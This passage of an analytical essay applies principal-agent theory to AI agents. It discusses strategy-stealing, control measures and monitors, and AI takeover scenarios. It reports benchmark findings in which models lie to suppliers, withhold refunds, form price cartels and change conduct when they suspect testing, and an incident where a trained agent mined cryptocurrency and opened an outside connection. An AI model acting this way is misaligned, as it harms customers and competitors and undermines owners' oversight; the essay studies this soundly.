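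Hanson replied in the comments that people can attack any theory's assumptions this way. He said that principals in ordinary life are often unaware of what their agents could do, so anyone who thinks this matters more for AI should build a model that shows it. The researcher Ben Garfinkel provided more evidence for Hanson's side, observing that since the Industrial Revolution people seem to have relied on more and more proxies and pursued them harder, and life has mostly improved.

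Some researchers apply the theory to AI. A comment under Hanson's post describes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson, in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a supervising agent that divides a task among specialised agents. If the specialists have goals of their own, they may deceive the supervisor, just as employees may deceive an employer. Small losses at each layer of delegation can also compound into a large one. If each of three layers delivers 90 per cent of what the layer above wanted, the owner gets about 73 per cent.

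### Keeping power away from capable systems

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think owners should keep an agent from gaining power instead of relying on its motives. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that AI may keep getting more capable indefinitely. They write that people who worry about superintelligence try to align AI with human interests because they doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from becoming powerful.

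A shop owner who followed their advice could let her agent set every price but not let it sign a lease. They do not want a person to approve every decision, because the person would either slow the business down or approve everything without looking. They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere:

- Audits check how well a system meets its stated goals before the owner deploys it, and at intervals afterwards.
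- Monitoring alerts a person when the system departs from its expected behaviour.
- "Least privilege", a rule from computer security, gives each system only the access its task requires.
- Circuit breakers stop the system when it crosses a set threshold, such as a daily limit on spending.
- Where possible, designers make the system's actions reversible.

Simpler and more reliable AI systems can also watch over more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their work overseeing AI and specifying what it should do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. Many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

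The argument depends on people not falling too far behind AI in ability. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will rarely be much better than people assisted by AI. They predict it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, an agent could talk its overseers into raising its spending limit.

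Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to do much to keep agents under control, because a poorly controlled agent would make too many mistakes to be worth using. Where the market fails, they turn to regulation. American steamboat, meatpacking and aviation companies all went through periods of competing at the expense of safety. They argue that such races end once regulation makes companies bear the costs of poor safety. They acknowledge that a company might be so large that its failure would do enormous damage before it went out of business, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

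Their essay gives the fullest account of how an owner could manage an agent she can't fully steer, because she doesn't need to know the agent's goals. But limiting the agent reduces her earnings, especially where a freer agent would earn most. An agent that can't negotiate contracts or speak to officials will miss some of the opportunities open to Christiano's automated company. Narayanan and Kapoor call the wish to let AI complete larger tasks alone an "ever-present temptation", but expect the added risk to discourage owners from going too far. The risk discourages an owner only if she recognizes it and bears it herself, and as Carlsmith pointed out, other people may bear most of it. The limits also have to work, and agents have got past some of them in recent incidents.

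*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum reply, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It also disputes that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. According to the later guide, a reader can also accept its case about slow economic change without accepting its case about safety. Slow adoption would give owners more time to learn how to control their agents, but they might still fail.

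### What company law gives an owner

Ordinary company law keeps people in charge, at least formally. Shareholders elect the directors. Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires every director to be a natural person, and British law requires at least one. If an AI ran such a company day to day, its directors would still have legal duties and its shareholders could still replace them.

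*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on principal-agent theory and the common law of agency, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. Human agents owe their principals duties such as loyalty and obedience to reasonable instructions. People who break these duties can lose their jobs or savings, but an AI has neither, so in practice the law has to influence it through the people and companies that build and run it.

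The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law may also permit a company with no people in it. Someone forms a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. She adopts internal rules under which the company does whatever a program decides, and then resigns as its only member. If the company survives her departure, the program can in effect own property and make contracts through it.

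Lawyers disagree about whether an LLC without members would survive. A widely copied model statute dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 days in a row. Bayern thought careful drafting could avoid such obstacles, but the lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that courts were unlikely to read the statutes this way. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. In 2018 he predicted that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and other antisocial business. He doubted that any one government could stop them, because a company can easily move to a place with weaker rules.

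A company without members has no owner whose wishes it could ignore, so it mainly threatens the public. It could still affect an agent's owner if the agent moved the owner's money into it. The shop owner, for example, would have to persuade a court that the shop's savings were still hers, and would then need someone able to carry out the court's order.

### Why work may be hard to take back

All technologies make some tasks easier than others, but *The steering problem* singles out machine intelligence because it can entrench itself. The profit-maximising corporation it describes can spread across the world, putting some of its hardware beyond the reach of any one owner or court. Its payments and moral appeals give other people reasons to defend it, and its political campaigns may weaken the laws that restrain it. Each of Christiano's conditions could therefore fail without anyone breaking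 the law, since large companies already lobby governments and hire guards.

In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano gave two reasons why people might not be able to take work back from AI. First, they may have nobody else to give it to, since an owner who dismissed an agent that did the work of six employees would have to find six people who could replace it. Second, an owner who gave up AI while others kept it would fall behind, as Clarke also argued.

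The AI systems might also be able to prevent their owners from replacing them. Christiano imagined 10 billion people living alongside 100 billion AI systems of roughly human ability. An employer who catches an employee embezzling can hire someone else, but if most of the AI systems in that world were working against people, they might already have taken over whatever people would use to replace them. He also expected AI to run most of the militaries that matter, unless people were very careful.

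Christiano's default picture of such a failure was a rich person whose instructions never lead to anything and who can't find out whom to hold responsible, much like the misled investors in *What failure looks like*. He did not think it would usually look like a war between people and machines, and he expected violent conflict mainly if people became very unhappy with their situation and tried hard to reverse it.

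Monitoring may not prevent this. In his 2023 talk, Christiano predicted that AI systems would do most of the detecting and correcting of bad behaviour by other AI systems, because people would understand too little to do it themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar, and Christiano expects it to happen even if things go well. But people would then have to trust the monitors, and the arrangement would fail if the monitors and the systems they watched went wrong together. If developers train both in similar ways, they may share the same faults. When an audience member said that people already depend on systems such as the power grid, Christiano agreed that the dependence was not new. He guessed that people would probably survive if every system trained with deep learning turned against them at that moment, but AI did much less of the world's work then than it does now.

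### Agreements to restrict agents

Owners could avoid such dependence by agreeing to run only agents that they can still control. Some people might break such an agreement for profit, and Christiano noted that some might break it because they would prefer a world run by AI. The extra profits could be large. Suppose a restricted agent increases a firm's capital by 10 per cent a year and an unrestricted one by 20 per cent. After ten years, a firm that broke the agreement would have about 2.4 times as much capital as a rival that kept it.

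Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggest that regulators could make cheating unprofitable, as they did with unsafe steamboats. But an inspector can look at a steamboat's boiler, whereas a firm can loosen an agent's restrictions in software and restore them before an inspection. The firm might also spend some of its extra profits on influencing the regulator.

Christiano compared the situation to nuclear weapons, where a small number of violators can endanger everyone else. He thought the danger would be greater if AI progressed quickly, many groups were developing it, or international politics was already tense. He was unhappy with the remaining risk because he could think of few other ways for humanity to damage its future permanently.

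### The 99-to-1 argument

Some unsteered agents may escape restriction anyway. In 2019 Christiano considered a world in which unsteered AI controls 1 per cent of resources and people control the other 99 per cent. He asked whether people could expect to keep about 99 per cent of the influence over the long-run future. His answer relied on what he called the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that people can match any plan an unsteered AI uses to gain lasting influence, and that with similar resources they would gain as much flexible influence as the AI would. Flexible influence is money, access or standing that people can decide how to use later.

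The argument, which he took from the researcher Jessica Taylor, has four steps:

1. Divide the people into 99 groups, each with 1 per cent of the world's resources.
2. By the assumption, each group has a plan for gaining influence that works as well as the AI's.
3. The 99 groups and the AI are then in equivalent positions, so each can expect about the same influence.
4. People together can therefore expect about 99 per cent.

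The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some games, the first player could use any winning plan available to the second, so the second player can't have a guaranteed win. Taylor's theorems cover only narrow kinds of games, and one theorem assumes that a group knows the other players' strategies in advance. Christiano admitted that he had no clean argument for the general case.

The assumption is most plausible for money, because a steered agent can follow the same investment plan as an unsteered one and pay the profits into its owner's account. It is less plausible for plans that exploit particular rules, such as an obscure parliamentary procedure that favours one side. Flexibility matters because people, unlike an AI that wants paperclips, are still working out their long-term aims. On this argument, they do not lose by waiting if they can gather influence in the meantime.

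### Plans that owners cannot copy

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, and put failure to align AI first because he thought it the most important. Suppose anyone can build a highly capable AI, but every such AI tries to fill the universe with paperclips. Building one would then be very useful to people who want paperclips, but to nobody else. Similarly, if a shop owner copies her rival's unsteered agent, her copy will gain as much as the rival's, but she will not be able to direct those gains.

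The 99-to-1 argument therefore can't show that owners are safe without steering, though it does suggest that they might need less of it. An agent would have to gain resources as effectively as its unsteered competitors and leave its owner able to decide how to use them, but it would not have to understand everything she values. This easier target was an important reason Christiano thought people could solve the alignment problem.

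Other failures on his list could hurt owners even if steering worked:

- An AI that has no need of living people can threaten to release a plague. Owners can't copy that threat, because their agents have to keep them alive. Similarly, a party with 1 per cent of resources might threaten to destroy the world unless the other side gave it half. (The weakness could also run the other way, since AI depends on complicated infrastructure.)
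- If an agent does whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect it by changing her mind. She could protect herself by avoiding other people, but few would accept that cost.
- AI systems with explicit goals may find it easy to agree on a compromise and act together. People who want to decide later need institutions to govern what they hold jointly, which is harder. Christiano thought existing ways of doing this were reasonably good.
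- People also spend resources on enjoying life. If they put only a tenth of theirs into influencing the future and the AI puts in everything, the AI's share of that effort is about 9 per cent instead of 1.

Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't quite true but is close enough to be useful. He added that a majority doesn't have to match a minority's plans, because it can often stop the minority instead. One reader praised the post but took its list to show that the assumption is mostly false, because an unsteered AI had so many advantages. Another asked how people could hold 99 per cent of resources if they had not solved the alignment problem, since unsteered AI would then probably hold most of them.

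### Whether an obedient agent can compete

Wei Dai argued that an agent that respects its owner's current wishes will lose to one that plans far ahead for itself. The owner may not recognise which resources matter, especially unusual ones such as a technology that takes decades to develop. If her agent relies on her judgement, it will repeat her mistakes. Wei Dai compared her to someone playing chess against a superhuman program, who may know that her opponent is gaining better positions but can't do anything about it except hand every move to a program of her own that plays only to win.

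Christiano replied that he had in mind much broader wishes than an instruction to start a car company. An owner could ask her agent to make money and keep her in control of the company and its profits. The agent could use everything an unsteered agent would know about gaining influence. Even if it understood nothing about her values, it could look for plans that help with many different goals. If she would think her rivals were gathering more useful resources, an agent working for her would go after those resources too.

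Christiano defined an owner's wishes as what she would want after careful reflection. He had good reason to, since an owner who can't tell whether she is still in control needs an agent that can. But Wei Dai noticed that such an agent might resist being switched off if it decided that, on reflection, its owner would want it to keep running. Christiano answered that designers might want to guarantee that the agent accepted shutdown anyway, in case it was mistaken.

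That answer preserves Christiano's starting condition, the owner's control of the hardware. It may also reduce what her agent can earn, because an agent she can stop at any time will sometimes stop when it should have continued. Wei Dai's objection is therefore strongest when the unsteered agents are far better planners than their owners. If they are only somewhat better, keeping a working off switch may reduce earnings only slightly.

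### How long a lead lasts

Even a small cost matters if it recurs every year. Suppose that owners start with 99 times as much as the unsteered agents, and that their holdings grow by a factor of a each year while the unsteered agents' holdings grow by a larger factor, b. The two sides are equal after t years, where

$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln (b/a)}.$$

If the owners' holdings grow by a factor of 1.1 a year and the unsteered agents' by 1.2, the owners' lead lasts about 53 years. If the factors are 1.5 and 2, it lasts about 16 years. The danger is easy to miss at first because, in the slower case, the unsteered agents hold only about 5 per cent of the total after 20 years and about 25 per cent after 40. By the time the agents draw level, the owners are roughly 150 times richer than when they started, so nobody would see the loss in the owners' bank balances. Christiano raised this possibility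 of people gaining wealth while losing influence in his answer to Hanson.

A one-time disadvantage has a much smaller effect. If people put a tenth as much of their resources into the future as the AI does, their lead falls from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1 and stays there as long as both sides grow at the same rate. Christiano suggested that a majority might recover some of this loss, for example by taxing savings. The calculation also assumes that people do nothing for decades. They could slow the unsteered agents' growth through regulation, or confiscate what those agents hold, if they noticed in time and still had the power to act.

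A sudden attack would make the growth rates irrelevant. One critic imagined two equally fast gunfighters, one of whom waits to copy the other. If the other's plan is to shoot first, the one who waits is killed before he can copy it. The critic thought current technology favours attackers so heavily that a hostile group with as little as 0.25 per cent of the world's resources would have a high chance of winning.

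Christiano's defenders replied that the assumption is that an equally good plan exists, not that anyone should wait and copy one. Christiano expected a steered agent to find such plans by the same methods as an unsteered one, without watching it. The defenders also pointed out that his list already included threats and recklessness. The critic accepted the first point but noted that the larger side can't strike first at an enemy it doesn't know about, and that a small group of unsteered agents would have strong reason to hide until it was ready.

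## Whether the agents that earn most behave as owners would wish

If making money conflicts with behaving well, the agents that earn most should also cheat most. Andon Labs has gathered evidence on this by giving a series of AI models the same simulated business to run.

In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' vending machine test, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to increase it. The model searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It pays a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers are dishonest and may quote absurd prices or switch the goods after a deal. Others go out of business. Andon Labs tells the model that the company it works for will give it no further help.

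In the competitive version, called the Arena, rival models can email, trade with and pay each other, but each has its own score. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the models know that their rivals are AI systems but see only human pseudonyms. They can also report each other to the management, but TechRepublic notes that nobody acts on the reports, which all get the same automatic reply. Price-fixing can raise a model's balance only in the Arena, because it needs rivals.

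### The results of 2026

In February, Claude Opus 4.6 finished its solo runs with an average of $8,018, well ahead of the $5,478 made by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It did so partly by cheating. According to the American magazine Inc., it offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then decided to keep the money. Claude World, a fan site, adds that the model's review of the year listed refusing refunds as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars. The model also got a 40 per cent discount by telling a supplier that it bought over 500 units a month from them alone, when it was also buying from others. In the Arena, it organised the cartel described earlier. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that it sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied this months later.

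Its successor, Opus 4.7, made $10,937 and behaved in much the same way. It received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and quoted real prices to its suppliers, yet it made more than Opus 4.7 when the two met in the Arena. This is the clearest case against a trade-off between profit and good conduct, although GPT-5.5 made less than Opus 4.7 on its own, at $7,524. Andon Labs also found that GPT-5.5 had joined price cartels, though it turned down every invitation in a later set of five Arena games.

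In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors, and no longer showed their lying and power-seeking. It also earned much less, for reasons that had little to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It accepted prices about twice as high, often left the machine mostly empty, and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. It did better when Andon Labs had it reason less, perhaps because it then ran out of memory less often. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, in a post copied by Backlist, noted that Anthropic, in its own report on the model, also named weakness against adversarial agents as a cause.

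In June, Claude Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 but still finished behind it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games in which Fable 5 started every price cartel but lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also planned to make a rival depend on it as a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the rival's prices. However, it would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 decided which acts to avoid based on how easily they could be detected rather than how much harm they did.

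Claude Opus 5 set a new solo record of $11,182 in July. Some press reports, including TechRepublic's, mistakenly attributed this figure to the competitive Arena. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, gives Arena results of about $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5 came second although it proposed or joined a cartel in all six games and broke 11 agreements with rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

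One of Sol's two cartels shows why these agreements did not last. Sol persuaded its rivals to sell no drink below $2.15, when each bottle cost the sellers $1.50, and then cut its own price to $2.14. Arena customers nearly always buy the cheapest drink. If three sellers share three customers at $2.15, each makes 65 cents, but a seller who undercuts the others by a cent gets all three customers and makes $1.92. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 matched the lower price the next day, and Sol then asked the management to punish Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

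The highest earner so far, GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515 and never lied, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). That September post covers three other models. All three deceived suppliers, but none colluded. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, but it kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. xAI's Grok 4.7 made $10,537 and wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235. It considered collusion about thirty times and refused each time, but it denied customers their refunds.

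In a result from November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth after spending much of the year considering whether it was being tested, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recalled details from the benchmark's published paper, treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap, and took customers' complaints for exam questions. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and haggled weakly.

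### Whether cheating paid

Comparing the solo results gives a rough test. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

| Model | Average solo balance | Found lying to suppliers | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No | No lies to anyone |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | Kept goods it had not paid for |
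| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Ignored refund requests, fixed prices |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Paid no refunds, fixed prices |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | Refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No | Paid refunds, fixed prices |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | Refused refunds, rejected price-fixing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Withheld refunds, fixed prices |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No | Paid refunds, joined some cartels |

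The six models that lied to suppliers averaged about $10,720 and the three that did not averaged about $10,890, so the table shows no sign that lying raises earnings. This is only weak evidence that honesty does not reduce earnings, because all three honest models come from OpenAI and may negotiate or plan better for reasons unrelated to honesty. Astra costs far more to run than GPT-6 Sol, at $810 a year in fees against $104. If the simulated money were real, an owner would keep about $14,700 with Astra and $14,320 with Sol after fees.

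Comparing models from one developer removes some of these differences, and here a trade-off between good behavior and earnings looks more plausible. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less. Opus 5.5 did not form cartels as Opus 5 had, and it also earned less. But Opus 5.5 made $1,947 less than Opus 5 even when running alone, with no rivals to collude with, so its refusal to fix prices can't explain that gap. Fable 5 does not fit the pattern, because it cheated more than Opus 4.8 and still lost to it.

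Withholding refunds seems to save an agent little, but lying to suppliers can be worth much more. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. If Sol's refunds cover the same six games, they cost it about $109 a game, or 1.5 per cent of its final balance. In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. On a soda that sells for $2, the lie raises the profit from 65 cents to a dollar.

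So a single lie can earn a model a lot, even though models that lie do not earn more as a group. One likely reason is that models still miss so many honest ways to make money. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, gives a human baseline of about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance. This is an estimate of what a good player could make, and nobody has earned it. If it is roughly right, a model gains more by keeping its machine full and finding better suppliers than by cheating anyone. Chasing profit helped the badly run shop described earlier for the same reason. A trade-off between profit and honesty might appear only once models have run out of honest ways to improve.

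### What an owner would object to

The same conduct gets different verdicts depending on whether the standard is obedience, the owner's endorsement or harm to others. An agent that invents a rival's quote to get a discount obeys the instruction and costs the supplier money. It is less clear whether the owner would mind, because bluffing about other offers is common in haggling. Some owners would be pleased with the discount, while others would worry about losing a supplier who found out.

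Refusing refunds is a better example of conduct that a real owner would reject. A customer who paid for a broken product can complain to the card company or warn colleagues, and the owner still has to sell to these people the following year. Scoring in the simulation ends after one year, so a good reputation on the last day adds nothing to the score. The models that refused refunds were maximising a proxy that left out the future of the business.

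The cases closest to the worry about resources and influence are those in which a model tried to control its rivals, such as Fable 5's plan for a dependent customer. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 began selling goods wholesale, offered rivals discounts only if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them, and threatened a price war if they refused. It also planned to install a second machine, although its job was to run one. Nobody had asked either model to gain power over other businesses, but that power was useful for profit, as the argument about instrumentally useful resources predicts.

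None of this shows an agent turning against its owner. In the cases Andon Labs reports, the money went into the owner's account, and the victims were suppliers, customers and competitors. The owner's clearest losses came from Opus 4.8, which treated people comparatively well but paid scammers.

### The instruction, the simulation and the number of runs

Commentators disagree about how much to infer from a model's conduct when it has been told to do whatever it takes. A person can lie in a board game such as Diplomacy and be honest outside it, so perhaps a model can too. But Diplomacy players have agreed to deceive each other, and an instruction to make money contains no such agreement. Many people would run a pretend business without cheating the pretend customers. A well-steered agent in a real shop might also ask its owner before joining a cartel, but the models in Andon Labs' set-up had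 nobody to consult.

The wording of the instructions probably matters. TechRepublic mentions another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which telling models plainly not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model. One extra sentence might therefore improve an agent's behaviour a good deal. But the owner would have to anticipate each kind of misconduct, or trust the model to understand a general ban on dishonesty. GPT-5.5 paid its refunds without any such instruction.

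Many of the models also knew that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", so its conduct is a poor guide to how it would treat real customers. Awareness of the test can also make a model look better than it is. Andon Labs thought Opus 4.8 turned down unethical plans mostly because it feared a penalty built into the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. Fable 5.2's suspicion may have reduced its earnings, so awareness of the test could distort comparisons of earnings as well as conduct.

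Petersson accepts that the models knew they were in a simulation, but he does not think this excuses them. He told Inc. Russia that people usually understand the difference between a game and real life, and that nobody has shown that current models do. Fable 5's behaviour gives his view some support. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later in the same run considered a price agreement that it could pass off as market stabilisation. If a model's judgement about what a simulation permits changes within a single run, an owner can't rely on it to recognise that her shop is real.

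The samples are also small, with five or six runs behind each solo average and four to six games behind the Arena results. Andon Labs reports a margin of error of $2,094 for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7, so Opus 5's record, only $245 above Opus 4.7's result, may have been luck. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is more than $4,300, which seems too large to be luck. The reports of misconduct are better evidence that a model will do something than of how often it does it.

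### Real shops

Agents in real shops have more often failed by being too obliging. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran Project Vend, an experiment in which a Claude model managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Staff messaged the agent and talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. They also prompted it to stock metal cubes, which it sold at a loss. The agent did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

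A later shop at the *Wall Street Journal* also did badly, after journalists deliberately manipulated the agent running it. Futurism reports that the agent, which had $1,000 to spend and worked under a second agent acting as chief executive, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

The agents that gave away stock and the ones that refused refunds both let their owners down. In the office, the agent put the wishes of whoever was talking to it ahead of its owner's interests, so an agent's harmlessness to customers is poor evidence that its owner can steer it. Real customers argue, flatter and come back the next day, while simulated ones send emails that a model can ignore. The models were different too, so the contrast doesn't show that the same agent would be generous in an office and ruthless in a simulation.

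Project Vend's business results improved in its second phase. But IntuitionLabs points out that a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles were all introduced together, so nobody can say which helped. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers a wider set of shops, with seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, six language models and more than 500 users. The machines had made more than $14,000 in total sales, about $2,000 each.

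More recent attempts with real money have not gone well either. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. In December 2026, eight of the businesses it listed, including a funeral programme printer and a Christmas website, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. Christiano's argument concerns agents that are very good at acquiring resources, and these agents were far from that, at least in ordinary commerce, even though balances in simulations were rising quickly.

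### Training on the audience's choice

Because Vending-Bench only tests finished models, it can't show what happens when somebody uses success itself as the reward.

Pan and colleagues' 2023 MACHIAVELLI benchmark was an early attempt to measure whether agents that score highly also behave ethically. They collected 134 text adventure games containing over half a million scenes and used a language model to label choices that involved deception, harm or seeking power. Agents trained by reinforcement learning to reach the games' goals tended to behave less ethically. The researchers also found ways to steer agents towards less harmful choices while keeping them competent, and concluded that agents could improve in both ethics and competence. However, the games' writers decided when treachery would be rewarded, so the size of the trade-off between the two depended partly on what makes a good story.

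In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them.

El and Zou tried two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate whichever message most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what audience members thought of the messages. Neither method penalised falsehood, though they had told the models to stay truthful. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages for false or harmful content.

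In the results for text feedback, the gain is how many percentage points above 50 the trained model scored against its untrained version.

| Task and model | Gain | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
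| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts, and both rose in both models. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. One pitch said a watch cover was made of silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone.

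The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. The percentages for harm are also relative increases from low starting points. Under rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57 per cent, or about five more misleading pitches per thousand. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, is large in both relative and absolute terms.

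Rejection fine-tuning raised that same Qwen model's sales by only 0.08 points, while its misrepresentation grew. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. El and Zou report a strong correlation between success and harm in eight of ten cases, but each case compares only an untrained model with two trained versions of it. The experiment supports the narrower claim that training on an audience's approval tends to increase dishonesty when nobody scores honesty, whether or not the dishonesty helps win that approval.

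The argument about measurable goals predicts this effect, and the experiment's design made it easy to produce. The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, so they could not catch a false claim or return the product. When El and Zou showed real people pairs of pitches by Llama, the people chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases. This confirms that the trained model's pitches were more persuasive, but not that the false claims made them so. A seller who has to deal with returns and bad reviews would have some reason to correct her agent, in line with the commercial argument for steerability.

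### An experiment that would settle it

A better test would start with copies of one capable model, so that differences in general ability could not explain the result. Researchers would train one group to run simulated businesses with the final balance as the only reward. They would train a second group for just as long on the same balance minus deductions for lies, broken promises and unpaid refunds, which they could detect because they built the simulation and know every true price. A third group would get no business training.

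All three groups would then run businesses in new markets, including some where lying is very profitable and carries no penalty. Half the agents in each group would be told to do whatever it takes, and the other half to run the business as a decent owner would want. Shop owners would read records of what the agents did, without knowing which group each agent came from, and mark what they would have forbidden, so that the study measures endorsement as well as harm. A smaller set of agents would run real shops, with the researchers covering any losses, to check whether conduct changes when the customers are real.

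This would need far more runs than Vending-Bench uses. If a single run typically ends about $2,000 above or below a model's average, researchers using six runs per group could reliably detect only a difference of more than about $3,000. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a $500 difference by the usual statistical standard, they would need about 250 runs per group. At GPT-6 Sol's price, 500 runs would cost around $52,000, which a large laboratory could afford, though the training would cost more.

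If the second group earned as much as the first and stayed honest where lying paid, owners would have little reason to accept a dishonest agent, at least at that level of ability. If it stayed honest but earned less, the difference would be the amount owners gave up in those markets by using honest agents, and one could judge from it how hard competition would push them to use dishonest ones. The worst result for owners would be a second group that matched the first group's earnings by cheating wherever the deductions no longer applied, even though its training record had looked just like an honest agent's.

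## Whether trained agents take resources and access nobody gave them

In Andon Labs' simulated businesses, agents cheated suppliers and customers, but the money went into their owner's account. If agents seek resources whatever their goals, they should sometimes also take things their owner never gave them. Since late 2025, developers and testers have reported several incidents that look like this. It is hard to tell whether the agents in these incidents had a general drive to gather resources whatever their task, or merely overreached, breaking rules only as far as their current task seemed to require.

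### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained a language model called ROME to write software and operate a computer. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), says that during ROME's reinforcement learning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by doing many calculations.

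The team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the violations kept recurring across several runs. When the team compared the firewall's records with its own training records, it found that the traffic matched episodes in which the agent was running code, and that the agent had started the steps that caused it. In one case, the agent opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall. The agent also used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

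Nobody had prompted the agent to mine or make an outside connection, and its tasks required neither. The owner clearly objected too, since the team complained of higher costs and legal exposure.

Press coverage gave the agent a motive that the team had not reported. Axios' headline, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, describes an escape and implies an intention to hide, and the article calls the mining a "side hustle". The team wrote that the mining "quietly" diverted computing power, but it reported no attempt by the agent to conceal it. It called the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of using tools under reinforcement learning. In its account of the incident, the team didn't say how many episodes were involved or quote any of the agent's reasoning.

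A drive for resources could explain these logs, but so could several other things:

- The agent may have been imitating people. Its training data included computer sessions collected from developer forums, and the internet has plenty of material about mining on other people's machines.
- A file may have told it to mine. The team built its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and a hidden instruction in one of them could have produced the same logs. The team later planted such instructions itself to test the model, but its account doesn't mention checking whether one had caused the incident.
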